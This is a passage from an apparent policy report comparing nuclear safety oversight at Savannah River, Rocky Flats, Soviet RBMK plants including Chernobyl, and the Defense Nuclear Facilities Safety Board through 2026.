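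Candid reporting is of little use if the people who receive the reports lack the knowledge or authority to act on them. Staff at Savannah River wrote many reports. A citizens' group obtained a database with some 14,000 entries on unusual events at the plant's radioactive waste tanks alone. Naval Reactors' prototypes had produced a similar number of incident reports, but the engineers who read those could change the reactors' design. Savannah River's reports went to a local office whose safety branch could not check DuPont's physics, and they often went no further.

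Independent scientists could have filled some of this gap, but they seldom saw the reports. William Lawless, a DOE engineer at the plant, wrote a report criticizing how it stored nuclear waste. His superiors decided not to make the report final, so DOE did not routinely release it. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *DOE and its own nuclear waste*, his former superior said that the information was too old and that DuPont had already adopted a number of the recommendations. Lawless objected that experts outside DOE had lost the chance to evaluate the report. It was not classified, so DOE could keep outsiders from examining a problem without invoking national security.

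### The case for the plants

Savannah River's managers were under pressure to keep producing. Nearly all of the 22,000 US warheads used tritium, which had to be topped up as it decayed, and the plant was the only source. Pentagon officials told Physics Today that a critical shortage could compromise national security by the following summer. Managers may have felt that shutting down a reactor was dangerous too.

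Officials disagreed about how urgently the country needed tritium. In October 1988 Joseph Salgado, DOE's undersecretary, said supplies were adequate while the department worked to "rectify past sins", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Steps for 'Rectifying Past Sins' to Delay Restart of A-Plant*. The United States then went more than a decade without making new tritium, because it could recover enough from retired warheads. But in August 1988 nobody could have counted on the Cold War ending so soon.

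The plants were also old. The reactors dated from the 1950s and had no domes to contain a large release of radioactivity. One had closed because its vessel cracked. GAO estimated that running the weapons plants safely would cost $15 billion to $25 billion, and Remick blamed Congress for not funding repairs that everyone knew were necessary. He also blamed those who broke up the AEC in 1975, because he thought the breakup had put the plants out of reach of competent regulators.

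Age and lack of money explain the cracked vessel and the missing domes much better than they explain the August start-up. A second physicist could have reviewed the calculation in a few hours, and a rule to stop when the prediction was badly wrong would have cost almost nothing. The problems continued after production stopped. In January 1989, with the K-reactor shut down, staff ran a routine test with a valve in the wrong position and damaged the cooling system by putting too much pressure on the pipes. *Du Pont Blamed for Reactor Damage* (Peterson, 1989) reports that DOE's investigators called this "symptomatic of systemic problems".

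The plant's defenders could also point out that it never had a reactor disaster. Remick wrote that none of the 30 incidents had caused a radiation injury, and that one reactor had run for 35 years without an accident that made anyone miss a day of work. DuPont was famous for preventing ordinary industrial injuries, and it seems to have been much better at that than at investigating odd behavior in a reactor. Naval Reactors had the reverse problem, handling reactor safety better than it handled asbestos.

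The absence of a disaster is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. By 1988 the reactors had run for a little over 130 reactor-years. By the rule of three, the true rate could still have been as high as about one disaster every 43 reactor-years, or one every 14 years with three reactors running. Counting injuries from incidents also leaves out harm from long exposure. An unpublished DuPont study had found more leukemia than expected among the plant's workers, and Alvarez writes that federal researchers later linked the leukemia deaths to radiation.

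### Two plutonium fires at Rocky Flats

The main danger at Rocky Flats was fire. Small pieces of plutonium can ignite by themselves in air, and burning plutonium gives off fine particles that can lodge in the lungs. Workers handled the metal inside gloveboxes similar to Camp Detrick's Class III cabinets.

On September 11, 1957, plutonium scrap caught fire in a glovebox in Building 771. The plastic windows burned, and the fire spread to the filters that cleaned the building's exhaust air. An explosion in the exhaust system helped carry plutonium out through the stack. Carbon dioxide did not put the fire out. The firefighters hesitated to use water because it can help set off a nuclear chain reaction in plutonium, but it worked when they tried it. The fire caused a little over $800,000 in damage.

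The second fire began on May 11, 1969, in neighboring Building 776, probably also from scrap that ignited by itself. It spread along connected gloveboxes, burning plastic windows and radiation shielding made of pressed wood fiber. The area that burned had no automatic sprinklers. As in 1957, carbon dioxide failed and firefighters resorted to water. The damage exceeded $26 million, about 30 times as much as in 1957, making it one of the costliest industrial fires in the United States up to then. The cleanup took about two years.

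The AEC learned part of the lesson from the 1957 fire. It adopted fire-resistant filters, and much less plutonium escaped in 1969 even though that fire was far larger. But the 1957 fire had also shown that gloveboxes could burn and that water could put out a plutonium fire without setting off a chain reaction. In 1969, workers in Building 776 still kept plutonium among large amounts of combustible material in areas without sprinklers. After the second fire, the plant installed sprinklers and fire walls and began filling some gloveboxes with a gas in which plutonium would not burn.

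Fear of a chain reaction was a serious reason to be wary of sprinklers, but it did not justify surrounding plutonium with plastic and wood fiber. The AEC fixed what had let plutonium reach the public but left in place much of what had fed the fire. Camp Detrick's wartime safety division had similarly done more to keep germs from leaving the site than to protect the people inside.

### The 1989 raid

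Building 771 had another safety problem in September 1988, when a DOE inspector and two employees walked into an unmarked room where workers were cleaning contaminated equipment. All three received small doses of radiation from plutonium, and the building closed nine days later.

By then Congress had voted to create an independent safety board for the weapons plants. But the next outsiders to force their way into Rocky Flats were dozens of agents from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), who arrived with a search warrant on June 6, 1989. They had arranged to meet the plant's managers on the pretext of discussing a terrorist threat. The agents suspected Rockwell of breaking environmental laws and concealing it, in part by secretly burning waste in an incinerator.

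Those laws let the agents seize records with a warrant, without the consent of Rockwell or DOE, and let prosecutors bring criminal charges. Neither GAO nor Ahearne's committee had such powers. By the mid-1980s the courts had established that ordinary hazardous-waste law applied to DOE's plants, although DOE could still decide for itself whether a reactor was safe to start.

DOE suspended plutonium work at Rocky Flats that November. In 1992 Rockwell pleaded guilty to ten environmental crimes, none involving the incinerator, and agreed to pay an $18.5 million fine.

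## Soviet RBMK reactors: warnings that did not reach the operators

On April 26, 1986, Unit 4 of the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded and spread radioactive material across much of Europe. Its reactor was an RBMK, a type that supplied electricity, unlike Savannah River's production reactors. RBMK reactors belong in this comparison because the ministry that made Soviet nuclear weapons designed them and kept their accidents and flaws secret, even from many of the people who ran them.

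### A civilian reactor from a weapons ministry

The Ministry of Medium Machine Building, whose name was deliberately uninformative, controlled the weapons program, whole cities closed to anyone without permission, and many of the country's best scientists. One of its institutes, NIKIET, designed the RBMK, and another, the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow, supervised the science. In July 1986 the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, heard that officials had assumed power plants would be as reliable as the ministry's industrial reactors. The transcript is in the National Security Archive's *Session of the Politburo of the CC CPSU* (1986).

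The weapons ministry ran the first RBMK plant, near Leningrad, while the Ministry of Energy ran those at Chernobyl and Kursk. Lessons about the RBMK therefore often had to pass from one ministry to the other, and the weapons ministry treated them as secret. At Naval Reactors, by contrast, a single office designed the reactors and controlled the crews' manuals.

The fullest technical account is *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), known as INSAG-7 after the group of safety experts who wrote it for the International Atomic Energy Agency. It includes a 1991 report by a Soviet commission under Nikolai Steinberg, a former chief engineer at Chernobyl who had joined the nuclear regulator.

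### Two flaws

An RBMK's fuel sits in about 1,700 vertical tubes that run through a stack of graphite. The graphite slows neutrons, which makes them better at splitting atoms. Water flows up through the tubes, carries away the heat and boils into steam for the turbines. In most Western power reactors the water also slows the neutrons, so the chain reaction stops if the water boils away. In an RBMK the graphite keeps slowing neutrons even when the water boils, and the water mainly absorbs them. When more of the water turns to steam, it absorbs fewer neutrons, so reactivity rises and the extra power boils more water. Engineers call the steam bubbles voids and the effect a positive void coefficient.

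Hot fuel absorbs more neutrons, and in normal operation this outweighed the steam effect. But the steam effect grew as the fuel aged and as operators removed absorbers from the core. At Leningrad's first reactor, it measured about minus 22 cents with fresh fuel and plus $5.10 later. The designers had calculated that if an RBMK lost all its water, reactivity would rise by up to $2 and then fall until the reactor shut itself down. Calculations from 1980 onward gave a rise of about $5, several times the amount at which a reactor runs away on prompt neutrons alone.

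The second flaw was in the control rods. The core was 7 meters tall, and beneath the absorbing part of most rods hung a graphite section about 4.5 meters long. The graphite kept water out of the channel when operators raised the rod, which gave each rod a larger effect. With the rod fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 meters of water above and below it. If an operator then ordered an emergency shutdown, the rod took 18 seconds to go all the way in, and as it started down, the graphite pushed out the water at the bottom. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so reactivity in the lower part of the core briefly rose.

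One rod doing this made little difference, but the reactor had 211, and the danger depended on how many the operators had raised. They tracked this with the "operating reactivity margin", roughly the number of rods' worth of absorption still in the core. With a margin of 30, an emergency shutdown cut reactivity sharply. With 15, the official minimum, it removed less than one dollar of reactivity in the first six seconds. With 7, it added reactivity for the first eight seconds.

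Nobody had done those calculations before 1986. Operators thought the margin was there to help them keep power evenly distributed across a very large core. The computer that calculated the margin stood about 50 meters from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a figure.

### Leningrad, 1975

*The Leningrad nuclear power plant Accident (1975)* (Yusov, Sheretyuk and Karpukhina, 2024) reconstructs the first warning, mostly from memoirs. On the night of November 30, 1975, the crew of Leningrad's Unit 1 was taking one of the reactor's two turbines out of service when an operator disconnected the wrong generator. The reactor shut down automatically. Xenon, the neutron absorber that later built up in P-reactor at Savannah River, began to accumulate, so the crew had to restart quickly or lose a day or more of production.

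The deputy shift supervisor ordered a restart. The crew withdrew nearly all the control rods, and the engineer at the controls adjusted the detectors so that a protection system would not stop him from raising power. Most of the core stayed inactive, but one small region became active and overheated. A fuel tube burst, and the plant had to remove nearly 100 damaged fuel assemblies. Estimates of the radioactivity released range from 137,000 to 1.5 million curies.

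Vitaly Abakumov, an engineer on that shift, later argued that nothing serious would have happened if the crew had followed the rules. The weapons ministry's own specialists seem to have been more worried about the reactor. In May 1976 the Kurchatov Institute wanted an additional, faster shutdown system to counter the steam effect, and a ministry commission asked for further calculations. The ministry added control rods and local automatic protection, enriched the fuel slightly and set the minimum margin at 15 rods, but it did not install the faster shutdown system.

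The official cause was a manufacturing defect in the tube. Energy Ministry staff, who were preparing to run the same type of reactor at Kursk and Chernobyl, could not join the inquiry or read its papers. Vitaly Borets, a trainee from Chernobyl, went to the control room the next day and asked to see the log. The staff there refused because the plant's director had forbidden them to share it with anyone from the Energy Ministry. On December 1, the day after the accident, the government approved the design of Chernobyl's Units 3 and 4.

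Chernobyl's operators therefore received the 15-rod rule without an explanation of it. Viktor Bryukhanov, the plant's director, told the Politburo in 1986 that he had not known why the limit existed.

### Chernobyl, 1982

On September 9, 1982, a fuel tube in Chernobyl's Unit 1 ruptured during a trial run after an overhaul, throwing fuel into the graphite. The local branch of the KGB, the Soviet security service, reported it to Moscow and Kyiv the next day (*On the Emergency at Chernobyl NPP*, 1982, University of Maryland Digital Archive). According to Rappler (2021), the authorities covered up a release of radiation "to prevent panic and provocative rumors".

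The Energy Ministry investigated but did not establish the cause or who was responsible. It still removed the plant's chief engineer and reprimanded Bryukhanov. Bryukhanov later told the Politburo that the situation in 1982 had been "the exact same" as in 1986, and that nobody at Chernobyl knew something similar had happened at Leningrad. He was defending himself, and fuel tubes can burst for different reasons, but the Leningrad file would at least have given the investigators another explanation to test.

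The KGB learned more about the danger than the operators did. In May 1983 one of its colonels concluded that the Leningrad, Kursk and Chernobyl plants were extremely dangerous, according to the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Chernobyl Nuclear Accident, 1986*. *Information about an Interview with Trusted Individual "Zh. V.A* (Nikifiorov, 1984) records a nuclear specialist's concerns about Chernobyl and Kursk. Both documents were secret. LB.ua (2026) argues from the KGB's files that the service put finding enemies ahead of reactor safety.

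### The rods, 1983

In November and December 1983, physicists starting up new reactors at Ignalina, in Lithuania, and at Chernobyl measured the rod effect directly. The Chernobyl reactor was Unit 4, which exploded two and a half years later.

The start-up teams proposed a limit on how far operators could raise the rods and a redesign to remove the water beneath the graphite. The Kurchatov Institute warned that shutting down the reactor at half power might add reactivity, and that further analysis would probably reveal other dangerous situations. NIKIET told all the RBMK plants that it intended to restrict full withdrawal of the rods, and it proposed that operators fully raise no more than 150. Steinberg's commission later found this limit too weak because it still allowed a margin of only three to five rods.

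Even that limit never took effect, and NIKIET did not change the rods. According to the IAEA group, the matter was apparently forgotten, and many people believed the dangerous conditions would never arise. In December 1984 a national council approved a plan to bring the older RBMKs closer to the safety rules, but its experts had overlooked some of the characteristics that mattered in the 1986 accident.

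This warning got further than the one from Leningrad. Both institutes understood the problem, and the plants had at least received a notice. The learning loop failed at the fourth step because nobody used the explanation to redesign the rods or write new instructions. Bryukhanov said he and his staff had been confident the emergency button was very reliable.

### The night of the test

The operators at Unit 4 were testing a safety measure. If the plant lost outside power, its turbine would keep spinning for a while, and the designers wanted to use that energy to run cooling pumps until diesel generators took over. The plant should have tested this before the unit went into service in December 1983. Earlier attempts, beginning at Unit 3 in 1982, had failed.

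The plan was to lower the reactor's heat output to between 700 and 1,000 megawatts on April 25 and then cut off steam to the turbine. That afternoon the controller of the Kyiv power grid asked for a delay. The reactor ran at about half power for another nine hours, which allowed xenon to build up. At 12:28 a.m., while the operators were switching between control systems, power fell to 30 megawatts. They raised more rods but could restore power only to 200 megawatts, and decided to run the test at that level. A later calculation put the margin just before the test at eight rods.

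They also had all eight main pumps running instead of the usual six. The water entering the core was so close to boiling that a small disturbance could turn much of it to steam. With few rods inserted, the steam effect was now strong enough to overcome the damping effect of hot fuel.

At 1:23:04 a.m. the operators shut off steam to the turbine, and the four pumps it was powering began to slow. At 1:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button. Steinberg told Nuclear Engineering International that there had been no alarm and that the operator pressed the button because the test was over. He compared what followed to a car accelerating when the driver brakes.

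As the rods came down, their graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core. A band of xenon had almost separated the core into upper and lower halves, so power could surge in the lower half alone. The extra heat made steam, which added more reactivity. Three seconds after the operator pressed the button, alarms showed power rising too fast. Fuel tubes burst, and the space around the core could withstand the steam from only about two broken tubes. The pressure lifted the 2,000-tonne cover, which tore the remaining tubes apart.

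The IAEA group was less certain than Steinberg about what started the surge. It thought the slowing pumps had probably added some reactivity and the rods were probably decisive, but that a pump failure or a burst tube could also have set off a similar accident.

### Two accounts of one accident

In August 1986, Soviet scientists told foreign experts in Vienna that an extremely improbable series of violations by the operators had caused the Chernobyl accident. INSAG found this plausible, and its first report, INSAG-1 (the IAEA's *Post-Accident Review Meeting*, 1986), also concentrated on the operators.

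The Soviet government already had a fuller explanation. On May 1, five days after the explosion, V. P. Volkov, a researcher at the Kurchatov Institute, wrote to its director, Anatoly Aleksandrov, blaming the rods and the steam effect. By Steinberg's account, the institute reviewed 13 possible causes in May and June and confirmed only Volkov's. But the council that considered the causes in June, which Aleksandrov also chaired, reduced them to operator error. In July, more than seven weeks before the Vienna meeting, Boris Shcherbina, head of the government's inquiry, told the Politburo that operators' mistakes were the main cause but that RBMKs were "potentially dangerous". Savranskaya (2020), in *Top Secret Chernobyl*, takes this as proof that the leadership already knew the design was at fault.

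The Soviet delegation described the steam effect in Vienna but not the flaw in the rods. Its leader, Valery Legasov, later told the Soviet Academy of Sciences, "I did not lie in Vienna; but I did not tell the whole truth." The physicist Andrei Sakharov heard him say it, according to *Chernobyl*, a 1992 paper by Shlyakhter and Wilson on the accident and Soviet secrecy.

Foreign analysts found the gap when they tried to reproduce the accident from the data they had received in Vienna. Some could not get a large enough surge from steam alone and suggested that the control rods had also added reactivity. Soviet experts acknowledged the effect at a conference in 1987. The people who measured it in 1983 had failed to get it fixed, but outsiders identified it within about a year of seeing the data.

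Steinberg's commission then checked the charges against the operators. NIKIET and the Kurchatov Institute refused to hand over the reactor's records, so the commission copied the radioactive originals, which the Supreme Court was keeping as evidence from the criminal case. It compared the operators' actions with the rules in force at the time, and INSAG largely accepted the result:

| What the operators did | INSAG's view in 1992 |
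|---|---|
| Ran the reactor below 700 megawatts | No rule forbade it, though one should have |
| Ran all eight pumps | No rule forbade it, though the flow in some pumps was too high |
| Disconnected the emergency cooling system | The chief engineer had approved it; it did not affect the accident, but leaving the system off for 11 hours was careless |
| Blocked an automatic shutdown linked to the turbines | Procedures required this at low power, and the shutdown might have destroyed the reactor sooner |
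| Let the margin fall below 15 rods | A real violation, and more dangerous than the operators knew |

INSAG still thought the operators should have stopped when they could not reach the planned power, and it called their improvised changes to the test especially reprehensible. But it now put more weight on the reactor's design. It also extended its criticism of poor "safety culture", a term it had coined in 1986, from the plant to the designers, builders and regulators.

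### Repairs within weeks

The government announced its main technical measures less than a month and a half after the explosion. Plants had to keep most rods at least 1.2 meters inside the core, which prevented the dangerous first movement. The minimum margin doubled to 30 rods. Each reactor got 30 extra fixed absorbers, later 80 or more, to weaken the steam effect. Operators were no longer allowed to run a reactor steadily below 700 megawatts.

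Larger changes took longer, but by 1992, according to what Soviet officials told INSAG, the plants had replaced the rods with a better design, cut the time for full insertion from 18 seconds to 12, and begun using more highly enriched fuel. Every operating RBMK also had a separate fast shutdown system that could remove more than $2 of reactivity in under 2.5 seconds. The Kurchatov Institute had asked for such a system in 1976.

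The Politburo also heard a proposal to stop building new RBMK plants but finish six units already under construction. Steinberg still had doubts decades later. The modern RBMK's designers say it can survive the rupture of nine tubes at once, but he said nobody had ever tested this.

### A ministry nobody could overrule

The RBMK program had no internal safety authority for most of its history. Until 1984 the nuclear safety regulator was a division of the weapons ministry. In 1975 it approved the safety report for Chernobyl's Units 3 and 4, even though the report lacked the required list of departures from the safety rules. Steinberg's commission later found that the design broke nine articles of those rules. Shcherbina complained that even after the regulator became independent, it inspected only the nuclear parts of a plant, leaving the pipes and turbines to other agencies.

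Reporting was plentiful but did little good, as at Savannah River. Soviet nuclear plants had 1,042 emergency shutdowns in the five years before 1986, 381 of them at RBMKs and 104 at Chernobyl. Ministries discussed events individually, and Shcherbina admitted that nobody had drawn them together. Staff pay also depended on output, which gave staff a financial reason to keep the reactor running. Bryukhanov earned a double salary for meeting his quota.

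Technical culture is harder to judge. By Steinberg's account, most of the Soviet Union's Nobel laureates worked for institutes under the weapons ministry, and people such as Volkov put unwelcome conclusions in writing. But the designers had never calculated the steam effect below half power, partly because Soviet computers were poor. Expertise was also lacking at the plant. Bryukhanov had trained in thermal energy and his chief engineer in electrical energy, and they depended on distant institutes to tell them what the reactor might do.

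No outsider had any leverage over the ministry before the accident, and even the Politburo seemed surprised by how little control it had. When Alexander Meshkov, the first deputy minister, insisted in July 1986 that the RBMK was safe if operators followed the rules, the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, replied that Meshkov had been "asserting for 30 years" the same thing. Steinberg thought brilliant people had become arrogant because the ministry was shielded from criticism and competition.

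### Did secrecy make the accident inevitable?

Shlyakhter and Wilson called the accident the inevitable result of secrecy. They argued that people who cannot hear about others' accidents can learn only from their own. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who ran the test, testified that he had not known about the earlier RBMK accidents. The aftermath of Leningrad fits their argument well, because one ministry stopped another from learning about a danger they shared.

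Their argument works less well for the rods. The designers already had measurements of the effect and had proposed remedies. Cost may explain some of the delay. The 1965 draft design had rods that absorbed neutrons along the full height of the core, but the final version used fewer rods and shortened most of them to 5 meters. Leaving fuel in the reactor longer also saved money but strengthened the steam effect. Shcherbina warned the Politburo that the safety measures would make the plants less economical. In 1986 some analysts suspected that planners had knowingly traded safety for lower operating costs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes*.

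When planners compared three reactor types for Chernobyl in 1967, the RBMK came out worst on engineering and economic grounds. They eventually chose it because the equipment was easier to get. Steinberg explained that the country wanted nuclear power quickly so that it could export more oil and gas, and that its factories could not make enough pressure vessels for the main alternative. The hurry affected construction too. In 1979 the KGB's chairman warned the party leadership about misaligned pillars and damaged waterproofing at Chernobyl, and officials filed the warning away, according to Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *KGB Report on Construction Flaws at Chernobyl* (1979).

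Hierarchy probably explains the inaction after 1983 better than cost or haste. Redesigning the rods would have taken time and money, but telling operators to keep them partly inserted took little of either, and the government ordered it within weeks of the explosion. Before then, nobody outside the ministry had the authority to insist on it, and the institutes would have had to admit that their emergency button could be dangerous.

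Secrecy helped protect that hierarchy by keeping the measurements from scientists who had no stake in the design. But secrecy did not make the accident inevitable. Naval Reactors also kept its designs secret, yet it sent incident reports to every ship that might have the same fault. Chernobyl's operators could have received a secret instruction about the rods in 1983 without any foreigner or journalist hearing of it.

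## Adding outside oversight to the US weapons plants after 1988

Chernobyl also made Americans ask who was checking their own government's reactors. DOE was checking the safety of its own weapons plants, and in 1988 Congress decided this was no longer good enough and created an outside safety board. The next energy secretary tried to run the plants more like the nuclear Navy. Of the six historical cases, this one comes closest to testing whether a failing program can acquire the conditions it lacks.

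### Why Congress acted in 1988

DOE's own task force had already warned in 1981 that the department relied too heavily on its contractors. Offenhauer, whose history the board commissioned from the Library of Congress, writes that Cold War urgency had long justified secrecy and putting production ahead of safety. The politics had changed by the late 1980s, as the arms race slowed, Chernobyl frightened the public, and disclosures about contamination and unsafe conditions at the aging plants accumulated.

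President Reagan signed the law on September 29, 1988, the day before the Senate hearing on the P-reactor start-up. DuPont's list of thirty reactor incidents therefore became public too late to influence the vote. An accident in another country and easing Cold War tensions seem to have done more to bring in outsiders than any of the plants' own reports.

Congress argued mostly about how much power the outsiders should have. Nobody knew how many weapons the country would still need, and some policymakers feared that a strict regulator could stop production in the name of safety, which they called "unilateral disarmament".

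### The power to demand an answer

The compromise was the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB). The president appoints its five members, who must be recognized technical experts, and the Senate confirms them. The board and its staff can enter the plants, read classified documents, investigate accidents, issue subpoenas, hold public hearings and require reports from DOE. But they cannot fine anyone, order a repair or shut down a building. The law also excludes Naval Reactors from their oversight.

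The board's main tool is the formal recommendation. It might, for example, recommend replacing unreliable fire pumps in a plutonium building. Under the original law, the energy secretary had 45 days to publicly accept or reject a recommendation and, after accepting it, another 90 days to produce a plan. DOE must then carry out the plan within a year or tell Congress why it needs longer.

This corrected the main defects of Ahearne's advisory committee, whose members the secretary chose and whose advice the secretary could ignore. It also gave workers with security clearances a lawful place to take a complaint. Workers at Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles and dismantles warheads, made allegations about quality checks on components that keep nuclear explosives safe. The board investigated and in October 2025 sent DOE a list of 19 ways to improve.

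### A submariner takes over

James Watkins, a retired admiral who had commanded a nuclear submarine, became energy secretary in March 1989. That June, three weeks after the Rocky Flats raid, he announced a ten-point plan. He sent inspection groups called Tiger Teams to DOE's sites and made at least half of each contractor's award fee depend on safety, health and environmental performance. He also told the managers who ran the work that they were responsible for its safety, as Rickover had told his engineers.

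Inspections and fees were easier to copy from naval practice than technical expertise and long tenure. DOE had few engineers who could check a contractor's calculations, and Watkins left after less than four years, under half a Naval Reactors director's term. The board pressed DOE throughout the 1990s to hire better technical staff, and was still studying Naval Reactors' methods at its 2003 hearing.

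The Savannah River reactors were the first big test of the reforms. Westinghouse had replaced DuPont as the contractor in April 1989. GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (1990) reported that Westinghouse planned to restart one reactor in September 1990 and the other two by March 1991. GAO expected delays of six weeks to more than two years. It thought employees' attitudes toward safety still had to improve, and noted that Westinghouse's policy on changing the culture included no way to measure success. Without a measure, DOE could count training courses and new procedures but could not easily tell whether an operator would now stop when a prediction failed.

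The board's first formal recommendation, in February 1990, was about training these same operators. DOE's own reviewers had urged such training since 1981. An outside body could be useful without discovering anything new, because it could make the secretary respond to advice that the department had put off acting on for nine years.

Only the K-reactor restarted. In December 1991, during the restart effort, a leaking heat exchanger released tritium into the Savannah River, and some water users downstream temporarily stopped drawing from it. The reactor ran briefly in 1992, and DOE put it on standby the next year because the Cold War was over and old warheads could supply enough tritium. DOE had spent well over a billion dollars on the restart, but the reactor ran too briefly to show whether the spending had made it safe over the long term.

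### What happened to accepted advice

Offenhauer reports that energy secretaries accepted every formal recommendation the board made in its first two decades and wrote a plan for each. That is an impressive record for a body that cannot give orders, but a secretary can accept advice without anyone fixing the problem.

Some of the board's recommendations did lead to improvements. When weapons production stopped, the plants were left with plutonium in forms and containers not meant for long-term storage. In Recommendation 94-1, the board asked DOE to deal with it faster. The board and DOE worked closely on a standard for stabilizing and packaging plutonium, which the board judged has made storage significantly safer. But the work fell so far behind schedule that the board issued another recommendation on the same material in 2000.

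Recommendation 2004-1, which grew out of the same inquiry as the hearing on Naval Reactors, called for stronger central technical oversight of DOE's most hazardous work. DOE accepted it. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE that runs the weapons program, used a chief of defense nuclear safety to give technical support to a central authority on safety. Every two years the chief's staff reviewed how well NNSA was overseeing nuclear safety, in effect an internal check on DOE's own overseers that DOE had added because outsiders asked for it.

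The reviews continued for nearly two decades. According to a March letter from DNFSB (2026), NNSA drafted a new directive for the reviews in 2024, and the board's staff met with officials in January 2025 to discuss changes to the draft. That August NNSA proposed canceling both the old directive and the new one, and it did so in December. NNSA may still choose to hold reviews, but those directives no longer require them. NNSA could undo this reform on its own because Congress had not written it into law, as it had the Naval Reactors director's eight-year term.

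DOE also ended its run of acceptances when it rejected Recommendation 2019-2, on protecting workers at Savannah River's tritium buildings in accidents such as a fire started by an earthquake. The board responded in 2023 by requiring an annual report on DOE's progress in upgrading safety systems there. Even a rejected recommendation could therefore keep a hazard under discussion as long as DOE kept sending the reports, but DOE missed the one due in April 2026.

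### The argument for a real regulator

In 1995 an advisory committee that Ahearne co-chaired proposed putting nearly all of DOE's nuclear sites under outside regulation. Supporters thought the public would not trust DOE to judge its own plants with only an advisory board watching. They could also point out that secrecy was no obstacle, because the NRC already licensed private factories that made fuel for the Navy's reactors.

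The board told Congress in 1998 that full outside regulation would delay vital work. The objection had some merit, because many of the buildings were decades old and unlike anything in the commercial industry. Fitting them to a licensing system could have taken years, and some of the delayed work would have been cleaning up dangerous material. But the board was also defending its own role, which a regulator would have taken over. DOE let the NRC try out oversight at a few of its sites and then dropped the idea in 1999.

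The two systems differ most when cooperation breaks down. The NRC can withhold a license from a company that doesn't hand over a document, but if DOE withholds a document from the board, the board's review stops and the plant can keep working. SUBSAFE puts the burden of proof on those who want to proceed, while the 1988 compromise left it on the board.

### One member out of five

The board needs three members for a quorum. It lost its quorum in October 2023 and again in early 2025, according to DNFSB's *Press Releases*. The acting chairman, Thomas Summers, finished his term on October 18, 2025, leaving Patricia Lee as the only member. Her term ends in October 2027, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (2025). She was still the only member in July 2026.

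Congress made vacancies more damaging in 2020, when it barred members from staying past the end of their terms in most cases, as GAO noted in 2025. In October 2025, The Spokesman-Review reported that the board would lose its ability to issue formal recommendations by January 2026 unless it got new members. The board could still offer informal advice, but no law requires the secretary to respond to it by a deadline. A president can therefore disable the board's strongest power by not filling seats, without asking Congress to repeal it.

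The DNFSB's staff kept working even though the board lacked a quorum. During the government shutdown that began in October 2025, DOE sent home most of NNSA's federal employees for the first time in recent history, while contractors continued nuclear operations. DNFSB (2026) told the energy secretary in April that it had monitored those operations throughout. The board, an advisory agency, was one of the few government checks still operating during those weeks.

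### Losing access

The board must tell Congress twice a year which requests for information the secretary has denied. In July 2025, it had none to report (DNFSB, 2025). Six months later, it reported delays but still no formal denials. In July 2026, it listed eight explicit denials since January and called its access problems the most significant in its history (DNFSB, 2026).

NNSA had shut the board's staff out of a regular call on which its sites share safety problems and lessons. It gave the board the slides, but without the discussion the board could no longer hear whether lessons were reaching other sites. NNSA also refused to hand over the technical reviews behind two permanent exemptions from basic nuclear safety rules at Pantex, saying the reviews were meant only for internal use.

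Another dispute stopped a safety review. The board's staff wanted to examine electrical testers at Pantex because stray current in a nuclear explosive could be very dangerous. They asked for 33 documents. NNSA cooperated at two meetings, but on March 11, 2026, it suspended its support while it considered whether the board had authority over the subject. It had not announced a decision by July.

Several of the denials were based on a DOE memorandum dated March 10, which DNFSB (2026) reproduces in an April letter. In it, DOE tells field offices not to share draft rules or internal deliberations with the board. If local officials think a request may exceed the board's authority, they must withhold the information and refer the request to headquarters. DOE argues that the board is an adviser whose staff have sometimes overreached, that not every building at a weapons site is a defense nuclear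 facility, and that Congress excluded the safety of the weapons themselves from the board's work.

Despite those limits on the board, the law requires DOE to provide whatever access "the Board considers necessary". The memorandum leaves out a sentence in the law that also gives the board any information on atomic weapons it needs for its other duties. DOE had tried something similar with a 2018 order, which board members from both parties opposed, according to ProPublica's *Nuclear Safety Board Slams Energy Department Plan to Weaken Oversight* (2018). Congress responded by narrowing the secretary's grounds for refusing access and confirming that the board could see internal deliberations. The 2026 memorandum revives positions that Congress had already rejected.

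DOE had earlier cooperated a good deal with the board. It reports giving the board more than 3,000 documents in the year to September 2025, in response to 181 requests (Department of Energy, 2026). But that year ended just before the trouble began, so these figures mostly show how much access the board could lose.

The Nevada nuclear site, where scientists run experiments with weapons material, was among the worst affected. Its field office cut the board's staff off from databases and safety meetings, and it now blacks out parts of the reports it sends them. The board's staff raised the trend with the office's lawyers in April, according to DNFSB's *Nevada National Security Site (NNSS) Cognizant Engineer Report for April 2026* (2026). Neugeboren (2026) reported on the restrictions in late November in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*. The public can also see less, because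 the board suspended publication of many of its routine reports on DOE's sites in July, according to Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops* (2026).

### Rewriting the safety rules

DOE was changing its nuclear safety rules at the same time, but it had already loosened some under the previous administration. In December 2024, it stopped requiring its nuclear facilities to use a standard set of quality rules from the engineering profession and dropped its requirements for safety software. The board objected the next month, without effect.

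Recommendation 2020-1 asked DOE to strengthen its nuclear safety requirements. DOE accepted it and had completed 11 of the 17 steps in its plan by late 2024. The unfinished work includes two orders on the design and safety analysis of nuclear facilities. DOE revised the drafts to meet many of the board's concerns but has issued neither order. The board wrote in March 2026 that progress on one had "slowed to a halt".

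DOE moved much faster on new rules for experimental commercial reactors. In late 2025, its officials rewrote the department's safety orders for a program meant to get at least three such reactors built by July 4, 2026. They shared the new versions with ten companies in the program but not with the public. DOE was again setting safety rules out of public view for work it wanted done quickly, though this time the work was on commercial reactors rather than at weapons plants. OPB's *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (2026) reports that the new rules sharply reduce security and environmental requirements, and that DOE published them a month after journalists revealed them.

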